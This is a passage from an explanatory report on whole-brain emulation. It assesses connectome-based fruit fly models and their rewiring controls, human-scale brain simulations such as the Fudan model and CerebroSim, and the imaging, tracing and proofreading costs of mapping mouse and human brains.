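In a real fly, more than 1,000 descending neurons carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord. Roughly 15,000 neurons there turn the signals into coordinated movement. Eon's simulated fly has no nerve cord. The brain model can signal "forward" or "left", but the controllers move the legs. Eon Systems compares the output neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake.

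In the announcement, *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026), Andregg called the result "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy", but didn't say what the 91% measured. He acknowledged that the fly could not form long-term memories and that the team couldn't trace its motor neurons, because nobody had scanned the body. The more cautious technical post described the visual activity as somewhat "decorative", since it had little effect on behaviour. It also noted that 15 milliseconds might be too slow for some actions, and that the demonstration did not prove that structure alone can produce everything a fly does.

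Philip Shiu, who led the work on the 2024 brain model and is now Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that the fly was "not a full blown copy" and that he would rather call it a digital twin or an embodied model (*'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*). Those terms are fairer, because the model simulates the causal steps between some sensations and some commands, but the trained controllers produced most of what viewers saw.

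### Could a simple script have done as well?

A programmer could connect the same controllers to a few simple rules (groom when there is dust, eat when there is sugar, otherwise walk towards the food) and produce a very similar video. The Carboncopies Foundation argued in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that even random signals or another animal's brain could look like a fly when connected to a body that already balances and walks.

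In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Brunton, Abe and colleagues connected a model of the worm's 302 neurons to a simulated fly body. They left the worm wiring fixed and trained artificial networks to translate between it and the body. The fly walked, although worms have no legs. One reviewer noted that worm circuits also produce rhythms, so the worm network may have contributed something useful. Another asked for versions with shuffled or random wiring, which would show whether it did. A simulated fly body can also move without a connectome. In *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion* (2025), an ordinary artificial network learned to make one walk and fly.

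The obvious control for the Eon fly is to rewire only the brain and leave the body, controllers, hand-picked outputs and virtual world unchanged. Each neuron should keep its number of connections and its sign but get different partners. If the rewired fly still groomed and fed at the right times, the real wiring would be contributing nothing. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* (2026) reported that Eon had not released the code linking brain and body, so outsiders could not run this test on the original system at the time.

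Eon's fly would probably pass this test, at least for feeding. In later simulations with the same type of neuron, sugar no longer fired MN9 once the wiring was thoroughly shuffled. But passing would only show that the connectome differs from a random network. It would not rule out a script, because a script can also send a sugar signal to the feeding controller.

To tell whether the virtual fly's behaviour comes from the connectome or from a script, researchers would have to test it in situations its programmer had not planned for. They could mix sugar with a bitter taste, for example, or silence a neuron deep in the feeding circuit, and see whether the virtual fly changes its behaviour as a living fly does. Shiu and colleagues' brain model had already passed some tests of this kind before Eon gave it a body. The video showed the brain model and body working as one system, but it added little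 evidence that the brain model was right.

### Adding the nerve cord

Two newer connectomes include the nerve cord. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026) maps a female fly, and another group mapped a male with about 166,700 neurons and 124 million synapses. With these maps, modellers can follow signals from the senses to the motor neurons.

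In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) simulated the female nervous system with Shiu and colleagues' equations, without retuning any values. They put it in the NeuroMechFly body and ran the rewiring control. Across nine arenas with walls and 32 odour sources, the fly with real wiring reached 95% of the sources, and the fly with rewired neurons reached 18%. When the researchers switched off the senses and replayed the first fly's leg commands from a slightly rotated starting position, it reached 2%.

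This looks like strong evidence that the wiring can navigate, but much of the navigation came from a rule that the researchers had written. In simplified form, the rule is

turn = constant × valence × (odour on the left − odour on the right).

The valence is a single number that the rule takes from the network. It measures the balance between neurons that promote approach and neurons that promote avoidance, both in the mushroom body, a brain region that flies use to learn about smells. The valence was 1.41 in the real network and 0.11 in the rewired one. When the valence is near zero, the fly hardly turns towards an odour, even if the rest of its brain works well.

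In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) rebuilt this system from its published description. His intact fly reached only 71% of the sources, but rewiring again had a large effect. When he fixed the valence at 1 for every network, the intact fly reached 23.5 of the 32 sources, the rewired fly 22.9, and a fly without a working mushroom body 24.8. With the rule switched off, the intact fly did no better than a random walk. Minnick and colleagues had seen a similar effect when they fixed the valence, and they acknowledge that their experiments do not show that the connectome computes the turn. A rewiring test can only show that the wiring affects the output the rest of the system uses, which in this case was one number.

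Muñoz Arias also ran the female and male wiring in simulated bodies to see what each could do. He labelled each added controller that the fly needed to carry out a command.

| Test | Female wiring | Male wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Extends the proboscis when sugar touches the mouthparts | Yes | Yes |
| Resists when something pushes a leg joint | Yes, more weakly | Yes |
| Signals take-off when an object looms | No | Yes |
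| Signals a retreat when something touches an antenna | No | Yes |
| Extends the proboscis when sugar touches the feet | No | No |
| Stands and walks on six legs | No | No |
| Stays upright in free flight | No | No |

Real flies do all of these things. The differences between the two columns are not evidence that male and female flies differ, because each column comes from one animal and the maps have different gaps. For example, the left visual system is largely unlabelled in the female's map.

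Shuffling the wiring in different ways gives some idea of how accurate it has to be. In the male network, sugar made MN9 fire about 51 times a second. The rate stayed between 51 and 54 when Muñoz Arias swapped connections only among neurons of the same type. But MN9 fell silent when he swapped them across broader groups, and almost silent when he kept every connection and shuffled the synapse counts. Feeding therefore seems to depend on which cell types connect and how strongly, but not much on the individual partners. The leg reflex weakened even when he swapped partners within a type, so it seems to need more accurate wiring.

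*How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?* (Guan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the leg circuits of two male flies with rewired versions, using a model that tracks each neuron's average activity instead of its spikes. A rhythm was easy to get even without the real wiring. In one fly, 9 of 30 rewired networks were at least as rhythmic as the real one, and in the other, 14 of 30 were.

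Coordination between opposing muscles did depend on the real wiring. Guan and colleagues scored each opposing pair by how much one muscle's motor neurons were active while the other's were quiet. A score of 1 means perfect alternation, and a negative score means the muscles work against each other. The first fly's real wiring averaged 0.31, and none of the 30 rewired networks exceeded 0.14. When they swapped connections between opposing muscles, the score fell below zero, although the rhythm continued. Swapping connections within one muscle's group had much less effect.

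A score of 0.31 is still far from perfect alternation, and moving single joints is easier than coordinating six legs. Muñoz Arias suggests that his simulated flies could not walk because synapse counts are a poor substitute for actual synaptic strengths, because the models lack neuromodulation and most gap junctions, and because the simulated body may not respond to forces as a real fly's does. His results can't show which of these explanations are correct.

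Sometimes the missing detail is easier to identify. Minnick and colleagues tested 15 pathways whose function biologists already knew, and seven behaved as expected without adjustment. The escape jump was one of the failures, because the neuron that triggers it makes only 13 chemical synapses onto the motor neurons of the jump muscles. In real flies, most of the signal passes through gap junctions. When the researchers added a connection by hand to replace these, the pathway worked. In the smell pathway, an odour activated 68% of the mushroom body cells that encode smells, compared with 5% to 10% in real flies, and the activity continued after the odour had gone. Reducing one class of synapse to 15% of its assumed strength brought the response close to normal. In both cases the researchers knew what to repair because biologists had already studied the circuit in living flies. Much less is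 known about most human brain circuits.

### Flies that learn

Eon's fly had fixed synapses, but Minnick and colleagues allowed changes in the 8,377 connections that carry smell information to certain output neurons of the mushroom body. When a simulated dopamine signal arrived, recently active synapses weakened, as they do in real flies. After six training episodes that paired an odour with the signal, the odour's valence fell from 1.41 to −0.33. All 20 flies reached the source of the odour before training, but afterwards they turned away from it and none reached it.

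But the flies also avoided the odour after receiving the dopamine signal with no odour present. The smell cells were active all the time, so the signal weakened their synapses even without an odour. In the repaired version, those cells were mostly quiet when there was no odour, and only training that paired the odour with dopamine produced avoidance. The faulty moment-to-moment firing had prevented a reasonable learning rule from working properly, so researchers may not be able to test learning rules until they have fixed the firing. The experiment also covers very little of what a fly can learn. The researchers supplied the dopamine signal, which the fly's own neurons would normally produce, and the handwritten rule still converted the valence into a turn.

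Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, used machine learning instead of the fly's own learning rules. They kept the brain's connections fixed and trained the properties of each neuron, along with small networks that connect the brain to a body. The model learned to walk, turn and fly, first by imitating an existing controller and then by trial and error. In the hardest turning test, its heading was off by an average of 8.3 degrees, compared with 13.6 for a rewired version trained the same way and 13.9 for an ordinary neural network.

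The real wiring therefore gave the model an advantage, but the rewired brain also learned to walk, so successful walking is poor evidence that a trained model works like a fly. Jin and colleagues also treated glutamate as excitatory, although it is usually inhibitory in the fly brain and the untrained models treat it as inhibitory. Training apparently compensated for reversing the effect of a whole class of neurons. That error would be serious in an emulation, but the model's success despite it is mildly encouraging for anyone who only wants a capable system. It suggests that brain wiring can be useful under a learning method it did not evolve with, even when some of the biology is wrong.

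## What have mouse-scale and human-scale simulations shown?

Two research groups have run simulations with 86 billion neurons, roughly the number in a human brain. Neither simulation can learn or hold a conversation. The most successful fly models have fewer than 170,000 neurons, but they start from a map of the fly's actual connections, and nobody has such a map for a whole mouse or human brain. Larger simulations generate the missing connections from averages, rules and random numbers. A big enough computer can do this for any number of neurons, so a simulation's size is a poor guide to its fidelity.

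### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

The neuroscientist Henry Markram launched the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005. Its first goal was to simulate a small column of rat cortex, down to the ion channels, on an IBM supercomputer. IBM researchers used similar machines to simulate many more neurons in much less detail. *Real-time million-synapse simulation of rat barrel cortex* contrasts Blue Brain's plan for 10,000 neurons and 50 million synapses with IBM's simulation of a billion single-compartment neurons and 10<sup>13</sup> synapses. When IBM compared its network to a cat's cortex in 2009, Markram called the comparison a hoax because the neurons were so simple.

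In a talk that same year, Markram said that scientists could build a detailed model of the human brain within ten years. In 2013 the European Union launched the Human Brain Project under his leadership, with a planned budget of about a billion euros. One of its goals, according to *Connecting the Brain to Itself through an Emulation*, was to develop hardware and software that could simulate a draft model of a human brain.

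Blue Brain published its best-known model, of a piece of rat cortex, in 2015. The team had no connectome, so its software packed reconstructed neurons into a virtual block of tissue and placed synapses where their branches came close together. Kumbhar, Hines and colleagues (2019) report in *CoreNEURON* that the model has about 219,000 neurons, with an average of 20,000 equations each. That is about 4.4 billion equations in total, for a model with one neuron for every 390,000 or so in a human brain. The model reproduced several patterns of activity from earlier experiments without separate tuning for each, but it did not perform any task.

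By then many neuroscientists had turned against the Human Brain Project. In July 2014 more than a hundred signed an open letter threatening a boycott, and hundreds more soon joined. They objected to the project's management and to its narrow focus, after its leaders had dropped much of the research on cognition from the core programme. Many also thought it was too early for a detailed simulation. Researchers had measured only a small fraction of what such a model needs and would have to guess the rest, and it is hard to tell which wrong guesses matter without knowing what a circuit does. Markram thought building the model was the best way to discover which measurements were missing. In 2015 a mediation committee largely agreed with the critics, and the project shifted towards shared data and software.

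The Human Brain Project ended in 2023 without a cell-by-cell simulation of a human brain. Jianfeng Feng (2023), in *Simulating the whole brain as an alternative way to achieve AGI*, considers The Virtual Brain one of the project's most successful results. It represents each brain region with a set of equations and has no individual neurons. French hospitals have been testing it as an aid to treating epilepsy. Nobody would expect such a coarse model to think, but it can be good enough to help a surgeon study how a seizure spreads.

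### A mouse cortex on Fugaku

In November 2025 a Japanese and American team presented a large simulation with much more cellular detail. It covers 86 regions of the mouse cortex, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. According to Guangnan Feng and colleagues, it used 145,728 nodes of the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Team member Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute in Seattle told GeekWire that the simulation represents each neuron as a tree of hundreds of compartments.

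Fugaku took at most 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity in the mouse cortex. Arkhipov said that detailed simulations often run thousands of times slower than real time, even when they are much smaller. The mouse cortex has only about 10 million of the 70 million neurons in a mouse's brain. But Arkhipov thought Fugaku could also hold a model of a whole macaque brain, which has 6 billion neurons.

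The wiring is much less exact than the cell shapes. The Allen Institute supplied data on individual cells and on the links between regions, as it explains in *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* (2025). To map the links, its researchers injected mouse brains with a virus that makes neurons produce a fluorescent protein (*Mouse Brain Connections Mapped*, The Scientist). The glowing fibres show which regions the infected neurons reach, but not which cells they connect to there. *Realistic coupling enables flexible macroscopic traveling waves in the mouse cortex* states that no synapse-level diagram of the whole mouse brain is available.

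The modellers therefore set rules for how one population of neurons connects to another. The released simulation software then chooses the exact position of each synapse at random within those rules. The version that ran on Fugaku may differ.

Neulite's guide, *Specifications and Limitations*, lists other simplifications. The software places the main ion channels around the cell body and replaces each neuron's output fibre with a short artificial one. Its only type of synapse has a conductance that rises and falls on a fixed schedule, so it can't reproduce how NMDA receptors respond to voltage. Those receptors accounted for much of the complexity that Beniaguev and colleagues found in a single cortical neuron. A model with hundreds of compartments per cell can therefore have realistic branches but miss much of what they compute.

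The simulated cortex was also at rest. By default, the released software feeds neurons a constant current, with no signals from eyes or whiskers. Arkhipov told GeekWire that the model lacks plasticity, neuromodulators and detailed sensory input, and he warned that a model can run successfully and still be incomplete or wrong. In May 2026, the Allen Institute reviewed progress towards emulation and used a much smaller model as its mouse example, with 230,000 neurons in the visual cortex. The institute expected a human brain emulation to take a few more decades.

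### A human-scale model based on one man's scans

The first of the two simulations with 86 billion neurons came from Fudan University in Shanghai. Lu, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, which appeared in a journal in 2024, describe how they built it from brain scans of Jianfeng Feng, who leads the project:

1. They divided the scanned brain into about 24,000 blocks, each 3 millimetres across, and gave each block a number of neurons in proportion to its grey matter.
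2. A second type of scan, which follows the movement of water along nerve fibres, gave the probability of a connection between any two blocks.
3. Software drew the individual connections at random from those probabilities.
4. The team adjusted the strengths of synapses until the simulated blood-oxygen signal in each block resembled Feng's functional MRI.

This procedure can't recover Feng's own wiring. The fibre scan doesn't show which way signals travel, and the team assumed that all long-range connections were excitatory. A different set of random numbers would produce a different network that fitted the same scans equally well. Functional MRI also gives only one signal for each block of cortex, which contains about 830,000 neurons on average.

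The neurons are leaky integrate-and-fire units. Four-fifths of them are in the cerebellum, where each receives an average of 100 inputs, and those in the cortex receive 1,000. Lu and colleagues note that a real neuron can have as many as 10,000. They report 47.8 trillion synapses, exactly twice the 23.9 trillion connections that the stated inputs add up to. This is probably because each connection acts through two types of receptor and counts as two synapses.

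The simulation ran on 14,012 GPUs, the type of chip also used to train AI models. Simulating one second of brain time took 65 seconds when neurons fired about 7 times a second on average, and 119 seconds when they fired 30 times a second. *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper on the same work, reports these timings for a simulation of only four seconds. It also lists an IBM simulation from 2012 with 65 billion neurons and 16 trillion synapses, so a simulation had already come close to the human neuron count more than a decade earlier. The new step was using one person's scans to set the large-scale structure.

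In a test with 15 billion neurons, an artificial layout in which each block connected only to two neighbours ran much faster than the brain-like layout, because spikes had to travel to fewer chips. A speed record for a simulation with convenient wiring may therefore be a poor guide to how fast a simulation with a real brain's wiring would run.

Memory also limited the simulation's detail. The chips had 224 terabytes in total, or less than 5 bytes per reported synapse, while an emulation that can learn might need about 20. Lu and colleagues left out signal delays and any lasting change in synapses, and acknowledge that such omissions may make the simulated activity differ from a real brain's.

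The researchers checked the software by inserting a small separate network into the large one and running the same small network on ordinary processors. Spike times in the two runs agreed to the millisecond. This shows that the program solved its equations consistently, but can't show that the equations are right for a brain.

### Did the human-scale model match a human brain?

At rest, the simulated blood-oxygen signals had an average correlation of 0.93 with Feng's, where 1 would be a perfect match. The team had kept adjusting the synaptic strengths to follow the same recording, so the result shows that the model is flexible enough to fit a scan. Predicting a new scan would be a much harder test.

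The team also fitted the model on a much smaller network, with 200 million neurons and 100 synapses per neuron, and used the results to set the synaptic strengths in the 86-billion-neuron version. It reports that networks of different sizes produce very similar blood-oxygen signals. If a network with less than a four-hundredth of the neurons can match the scan, the match is little evidence that the other neurons behave as they do in a brain.

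In a further experiment, one of the authors looked at 30 pictures in a scanner and rated how pleasant each one was. The researchers used the scan to work out what input currents would reproduce the activity in his primary visual cortex, injected those currents into the model in place of the pictures, and let the activity spread. The simulated signals had an average correlation of 0.53 with the real ones across the whole brain and 0.35 in the brainstem.

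They then fitted a simple statistical formula to the man's real brain activity and ratings, and applied it to the simulated activity. Its predictions correlated with his actual ratings at 0.575, accounting for about a third of the variation. In *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, a commentary on the work, Wang and Aimone (2024) credit it with "targeting a functional cognitive task" but say that such experiments can only "paint the brain in broad strokes".

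The simulation got its information about each picture from the brain of a man who had already seen it, and a formula fitted to that same brain turned the result into a rating. The model therefore did not view or judge the pictures itself. A useful control would be to predict the ratings directly from activity in the man's visual cortex. If that worked just as well, the simulated brain would be adding nothing to the prediction.

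Jianfeng Feng is confident that a cell-level simulation of the whole brain will lead to AGI. He argues that today's AI copies only fragments of the brain, such as the visual pathway that recognises objects. Understanding language, however, seems to involve the whole brain, and the brain works normally only as a whole.

He may be right that some abilities need many regions working together. But the Fudan model includes every region mainly in the sense that each has roughly the right number of neurons and roughly the right links to other regions. Outside the cortex, each block is a random network of excitatory and inhibitory cells. A person's knowledge of English depends on particular connections that years of listening and speaking have shaped, and an MRI scan doesn't measure them. Adding the remaining regions can't supply that knowledge, and the model can't learn it.

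### CerebroSim

In September 2026 Guangnan Feng and colleagues at Sun Yat-sen University described a simulation with the same number of neurons and more synapses. Their software, CerebroSim, ran 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of the Chinese supercomputer LineShine. About 16 billion of the neurons are in the cortex and 70 billion elsewhere.

The neurons are again integrate-and-fire point neurons. Brain scans set the number of neurons in each block and the probability of connections between blocks. The software draws the individual connections at random, and their strengths and delays from bell curves. The delays are an improvement on the Fudan model. The cortex is divided into 18,432 blocks, the same as the number of computer nodes in the largest run, so both the computer and the anatomy may have influenced the division.

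The synapses never change. Feng and colleagues say there isn't yet enough biological evidence to set learning rules reliably across a whole brain. Fixed synapses also let the software regenerate connections instead of storing them. In a test on a small part of the brain, regenerating connections and using a more compact index cut memory use to about 22% of the original.

The core of the run took about 2,900 seconds of computing. Feng and colleagues don't state how much simulated time that covered, so we can't tell how much slower CerebroSim was than a real brain. Their speed results show how well the work divides among more nodes. For example, quadrupling the nodes from 4,608 to 18,432 made the simulation nearly four times as fast.

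Feng and colleagues used the model to try to reproduce resting activity in a healthy brain and in one with epilepsy. They show the spikes of 5,638 neurons from four blocks, about one neuron in every 15 million. Firing is steady in the healthy version and more irregular and clustered in the epileptic one. The difference is plausible, but many small random networks can also switch between steady and irregular firing when the balance of excitation and inhibition changes. Feng and colleagues also acknowledge an "apparent mismatch" between the output of spiking simulations and functional MRI, which they hope better models of blood flow will reduce.

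| | Fugaku mouse cortex | Lu and colleagues | CerebroSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 9 million | 86 billion | 86 billion |
| Synapses | 26 billion | 47.8 trillion | 100 trillion |
| Neuron model | Hundreds of compartments | Single point | Single point |
| Source of large-scale wiring | Fluorescent tracing in mice | MRI of one person | MRI |
| Lasting plasticity | None | None | None |
| Time to simulate one second | Up to 32 seconds | 65 to 119 seconds | Not reported |

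Neither human-scale simulation was built to perform cognitive tasks. The Fudan picture experiment comes closest, but a person, not the model, looked at the pictures. Both models have enough neurons for a "minimal brain emulation", but neither meets the requirement that connections come from an accurate synapse-level connectome.

Adding plasticity would make speed more important. Wang and Aimone point out that synapses can take months to rewire and that many neurological conditions develop over weeks and months, so researchers would ideally run simulations much faster than real time. At the Fudan model's best speed, one day of experience would take 65 days to simulate, and the first five years of a child's life would take 325 years.

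Bigger machines will allow larger and faster runs. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* estimates that the European supercomputer JUPITER could hold a network of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, built directly in the chips' memory. But that estimate is also for a randomly connected test network.

### Predicting activity without copying the circuit

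Other researchers train an artificial network to predict what real neurons will do, without simulating the biology. A leading example is the 2025 model of mouse visual cortex by Eric Wang, Andreas Tolias and colleagues, described in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*. They used more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice that watched video clips while a microscope tracked the activity of tens of thousands of neurons.

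The network receives the video and measurements of the mouse's eye movements, pupil size and running. A large shared part learns to extract features from the video, and a small set of numbers for each neuron determines how that neuron responds to those features. To model a new mouse, the researchers keep the shared part and fit only the numbers for that mouse's neurons, which takes much less data than training a whole new network.

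The model was trained on natural video, but it also predicted responses to moving dots and noise patterns accurately enough to identify which direction of movement many individual neurons preferred. Predicting responses to new kinds of stimuli is a stronger test than matching a recording used for fitting, and neither human-scale simulation has passed a comparable test. For a mouse whose visual cortex other researchers had mapped in detail, the numbers describing each neuron's responses also helped predict its anatomical type.

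Even so, the model is a simulation in the narrow sense. Its predicted neurons don't send signals to one another, so deleting one has no effect on the rest. A researcher could silence one class of cell in the Fugaku model to predict the effect of a drug, though the answer might be wrong. The trained model has no circuit in which to try this. It also covers only part of the brain, and it predicts calcium signals, which are slower than spikes. It responds to video without choosing actions, and its weights are fixed, so it doesn't learn as the mouse would.

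A model could in principle combine the strengths of both approaches by fixing its connections to match a real circuit and training the unknown values. Lappalainen, Turaga and colleagues did this for the fly's motion-detecting pathway. Doing the same for a whole mouse brain would require a map of its connections down to single synapses.

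## Could a human brain be measured in enough detail to copy it?

An emulation needs a map of the brain's structure and recordings of its activity, which show when neurons fire and how they respond to input. Researchers map structure in dead tissue that chemicals hold in place, so the imaging can take years. Activity stops when the brain dies, so researchers have to record it in a living animal or person, quickly and without doing much damage.

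Zanichelli and colleagues think mapping the wiring of a mammal's brain would be enormously expensive, but they see no basic physical obstacle to it. However, they expect that we will never be able to record every neuron in a human brain. Anyone trying to copy a human brain would therefore have to infer much of its activity from its structure.

### From a brain to a wiring diagram

Mapping a brain takes five steps:

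1. **Fixing.** Chemicals preserve the tissue soon after death, before its fine structure decays.
2. **Slicing or expanding.** For an electron microscope, a machine cuts the tissue into sections tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). For a light microscope, researchers soak it in a gel that swells and enlarges it.
3. **Imaging.** Microscopes photograph every part of the tissue.
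4. **Tracing.** Software aligns the images and follows each neuron from one to the next.
5. **Proofreading.** People check the traced neurons and correct mistakes.

Mapping even a small brain requires a huge number of images. Davi Bock's laboratory took 21 million for the fruit fly connectome, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026).

*Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* describes two kinds of tracing error. A false split breaks one neuron into pieces, so the map loses some of that neuron's connections. A false merge joins parts of different neurons, so one cell gains connections that belong to another. Lost or damaged sections also make tracing harder. In *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing*, Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025) point out that nobody had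 yet traced neurons through sliced tissue measuring even one millimetre in all three dimensions.

### Electron microscopes and expanded tissue

Electron microscopes produced nearly all existing connectomes. Their greyscale images show the location and size of each synapse, but very little about receptors, ion channels or neuromodulators.

An ordinary light microscope can't separate details less than about 200 nanometres apart, which is too coarse for tracing. Expansion microscopy, first reported in 2015, enlarges the tissue to get around this. If tissue swells evenly to five times its width, the microscope can separate details that were originally 200 / 5 = 40 nanometres apart. At twenty times, the limit is 10 nanometres. Researchers can also wash expanded tissue with antibodies that make chosen proteins glow. Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues showed that light microscopy can support tracing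 down to single synapses in *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* (2025).

PRISM, from the nonprofit E11 Bio, uses this ability to make tracing easier. Payne and colleagues injected mouse brains with a mixture of viruses, each of which makes neurons produce one of 18 marker proteins. Each neuron takes up a random selection of the viruses, and the resulting combination of proteins acts as a barcode. Eighteen proteins allow 2<sup>18</sup> − 1 = 262,143 possible barcodes. The researchers then expanded slices of the hippocampus fivefold and stained them for the 18 markers and five synaptic proteins. Software used the barcodes to separate neighbouring cells and to rejoin pieces of the same cell across gaps. With barcodes, it traced labelled neurons eight times as far before making an error as it did without them.

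Payne and colleagues estimate that about 100,000 different barcodes occurred in that brain. A mouse has 70 million neurons, so if the whole brain were labelled, each barcode would appear in about 700 cells. That may not matter much, because the software compares only fragments that lie near each other. A bigger difficulty for human brains is that neurons have to make the markers while they are alive, so a person would need viruses delivered throughout their brain before death.

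| | Electron microscopy | Expansion microscopy |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | About 10 nanometres or finer | About 20 nanometres across at high expansion; 35 × 35 × 80 in PRISM |
| Speed | About 5 cubic millimetres per microscope per year | Whole mouse brains much faster, but at lower resolution |
| Molecules | Very few | About 20 proteins |
| Main difficulty | Slow imaging and costly tracing | Uneven swelling and staining in large samples |

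X-ray imaging is faster than electron microscopy but currently less precise. The SYNAPSE collaboration of Asian and Pacific laboratories plans to image a human brain at a resolution of 300 nanometres and has reached a speed of one cubic millimetre per minute. At that speed, imaging 1.2 million cubic millimetres of human brain would take a little over two years. The images would show cells and long fibres but not individual synapses.

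### The largest maps so far

In 1979 Francis Crick, who helped discover the structure of DNA, said it was not worth asking for the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain and the firing of all its neurons, because that was impossible. In 2025 the American project MICrONS published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, and the Californian broadcaster KION recalled Crick's remark.

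MICrONS has achieved part of what Crick described. The mapped tissue contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million automatically detected synapses. Before mapping it, researchers recorded its activity while the mouse watched video clips. Andreas Tolias, one of the project's leaders, told Princeton University (2025) that the data were unique because they combined structure and function in one experiment. But the recordings did not capture every neuron's spikes, and most of the wiring still contains errors. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* reports that proofreaders had made 1,046,656 edits by September 2024. Proofreading was still under way two years later.

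The largest human sample mapped at this resolution is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of a brain. Surgeons removed it from a person with epilepsy. The images take up 1.4 petabytes, and software found about 16,000 neurons and 150 million synapses. Experts needed more than three and a half hours to correct the software's reconstruction of each neuron, and the original release included only 104 corrected cells.

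No mammal's brain is close to being fully mapped. In September 2026, Google and its partners published the full map of the male fly's brain and nerve cord, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls the largest brain map to date. The next American target is about 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, or 2% to 3% of the whole brain. The scanning is planned for 2028, according to Schons.

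### What AI has done to the cost

The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent projects in small animals cost about $100. Proofreading accounts for much of the remaining cost. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* reports that 29 experts spent an estimated 44 person-years proofreading the male fly. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about half an hour for each of its 166,700 neurons. A mouse neuron is much bigger, and Schons says correcting one can take 40 hours or more.

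In May 2025, Google released PATHFINDER, an AI system that reduces this work. It divides the images into short pieces of neuron and searches for ways to join them. A second network, trained on neurons that people have checked, tests whether each joined shape looks like a real neuron. In a test on nerve fibres from mouse cortex, PATHFINDER made about a tenth as many errors as earlier software. That let a person proofread about 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour, up to 84 times as much as earlier estimates for a mouse brain.

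A mouse brain is about 500 cubic millimetres, or 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> cubic micrometres. At PATHFINDER's rate,

5 × 10<sup>11</sup> / 67,200 ≈ 7.4 million hours,

or about 3,700 person-years. Google's later work gives nearly the same total. Januszewski and Rieger (2026), in *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping*, report that training PATHFINDER partly on artificial neuron shapes cut its errors by 4.4%, which would save 157 person-years on a mouse brain. If the work is proportional to the errors, the total before that improvement was 157 / 0.044, or about 3,600 person-years.

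Estimates of what this proofreading would cost still differ by a factor of several hundred:

| Basis of the estimate | Cost of proofreading a mouse brain |
|---|---|
| $1,000 per neuron, Schons's current figure for rodents | $70 billion |
| Wellcome Trust estimate from 2023 | $7 billion to $21 billion |
| The same estimate with 84 times less work | $80 million to $250 million |

The estimates differ mainly because the two higher ones describe proofreading without PATHFINDER's full saving. They also differ in which neurons they count. Forty hours is realistic for thoroughly proofreading a large cortical cell, but most mouse neurons are small cells in the cerebellum. PATHFINDER's rate implies an average of about six minutes per neuron.

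The lowest estimate could be too optimistic. PATHFINDER's test covered one piece of cortex, and a whole brain has longer fibres, other cell types and more damaged sections. Januszewski and Rieger themselves describe complete mammalian brains as "far out of reach". But Schons thinks that PATHFINDER, expansion microscopy and protein barcodes together make a complete mouse map possible in about five years for $100 million. Nobody has yet combined the three at close to that scale.

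Other AI systems can make individual proofreading decisions. *ConnectomeBench2* (Brown, Farkas and colleagues, 2026) provides more than 716,000 decisions by human experts for training and testing them. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), networks trained on these decisions scored about 94% on possible splits and 91% on possible merges, where guessing scores 50%. Two general-purpose models without that training, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, scored 57% to 76% on a smaller set. Networks trained only on mouse and fly tissue did worse on human tissue, where the best score on merges was 77%.

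An error rate of 6% would still leave 60,000 mistakes in every million decisions. A model of a typical brain might tolerate many of them, because some fly circuits kept working when researchers swapped connections between neurons of the same type. False merges are more dangerous, since just one can give a cell thousands of wrong connections.

### Scaling up to a human brain

The table below scales the cost of electron microscopy from one cubic millimetre to a human brain. It assumes:

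- a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres and a human brain of 1.2 million
- images with points 10 nanometres wide in every direction, stored as two bytes each
- imaging at the speed and price in the Wellcome estimate, which has 20 microscopes scanning a mouse brain in five years for $200 million to $300 million
- $800 million to align and trace a mouse brain's images, the sum that E11 Bio (2024) takes from the same estimate
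- proofreading at PATHFINDER's rate by people who cost $30 an hour

| | One cubic millimetre | Mouse brain | Human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 2 petabytes | 1,000 petabytes | 2.4 million petabytes |
| Microscope-years | 0.2 | 100 | 240,000 |
| Proofreading hours | 15,000 | 7.4 million | 18 billion |
| Imaging | $0.4–0.6 million | $200–300 million | $480–720 billion |
| Aligning and tracing | $1.6 million | $800 million | $1.9 trillion |
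| Proofreading | $0.45 million | $220 million | $540 billion |

Mapping a human brain would cost about $3 trillion, or $35 per neuron. Imaging it within ten years would take 24,000 microscopes, close to the 30,000 that Zanichelli and colleagues cite. Proofreading the map would take nine million people working full time for a year. Before PATHFINDER, proofreading alone would have cost $17 trillion to $50 trillion.

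Schons's estimate for a first human connectome is far lower, at about $100 billion. He multiplies the cost of a mouse project, roughly $100 million, by 1,000, which is close to the ratio of human to mouse neurons. But the amount of tissue to scan depends on volume, and a human brain has 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain. He also assumes that software will do nearly all the proofreading and that cheaper methods will replace those in the Wellcome estimate. If so, a human map would cost about as much as a very large international science programme. Reaching $1 billion would require a price of about one cent per neuron.

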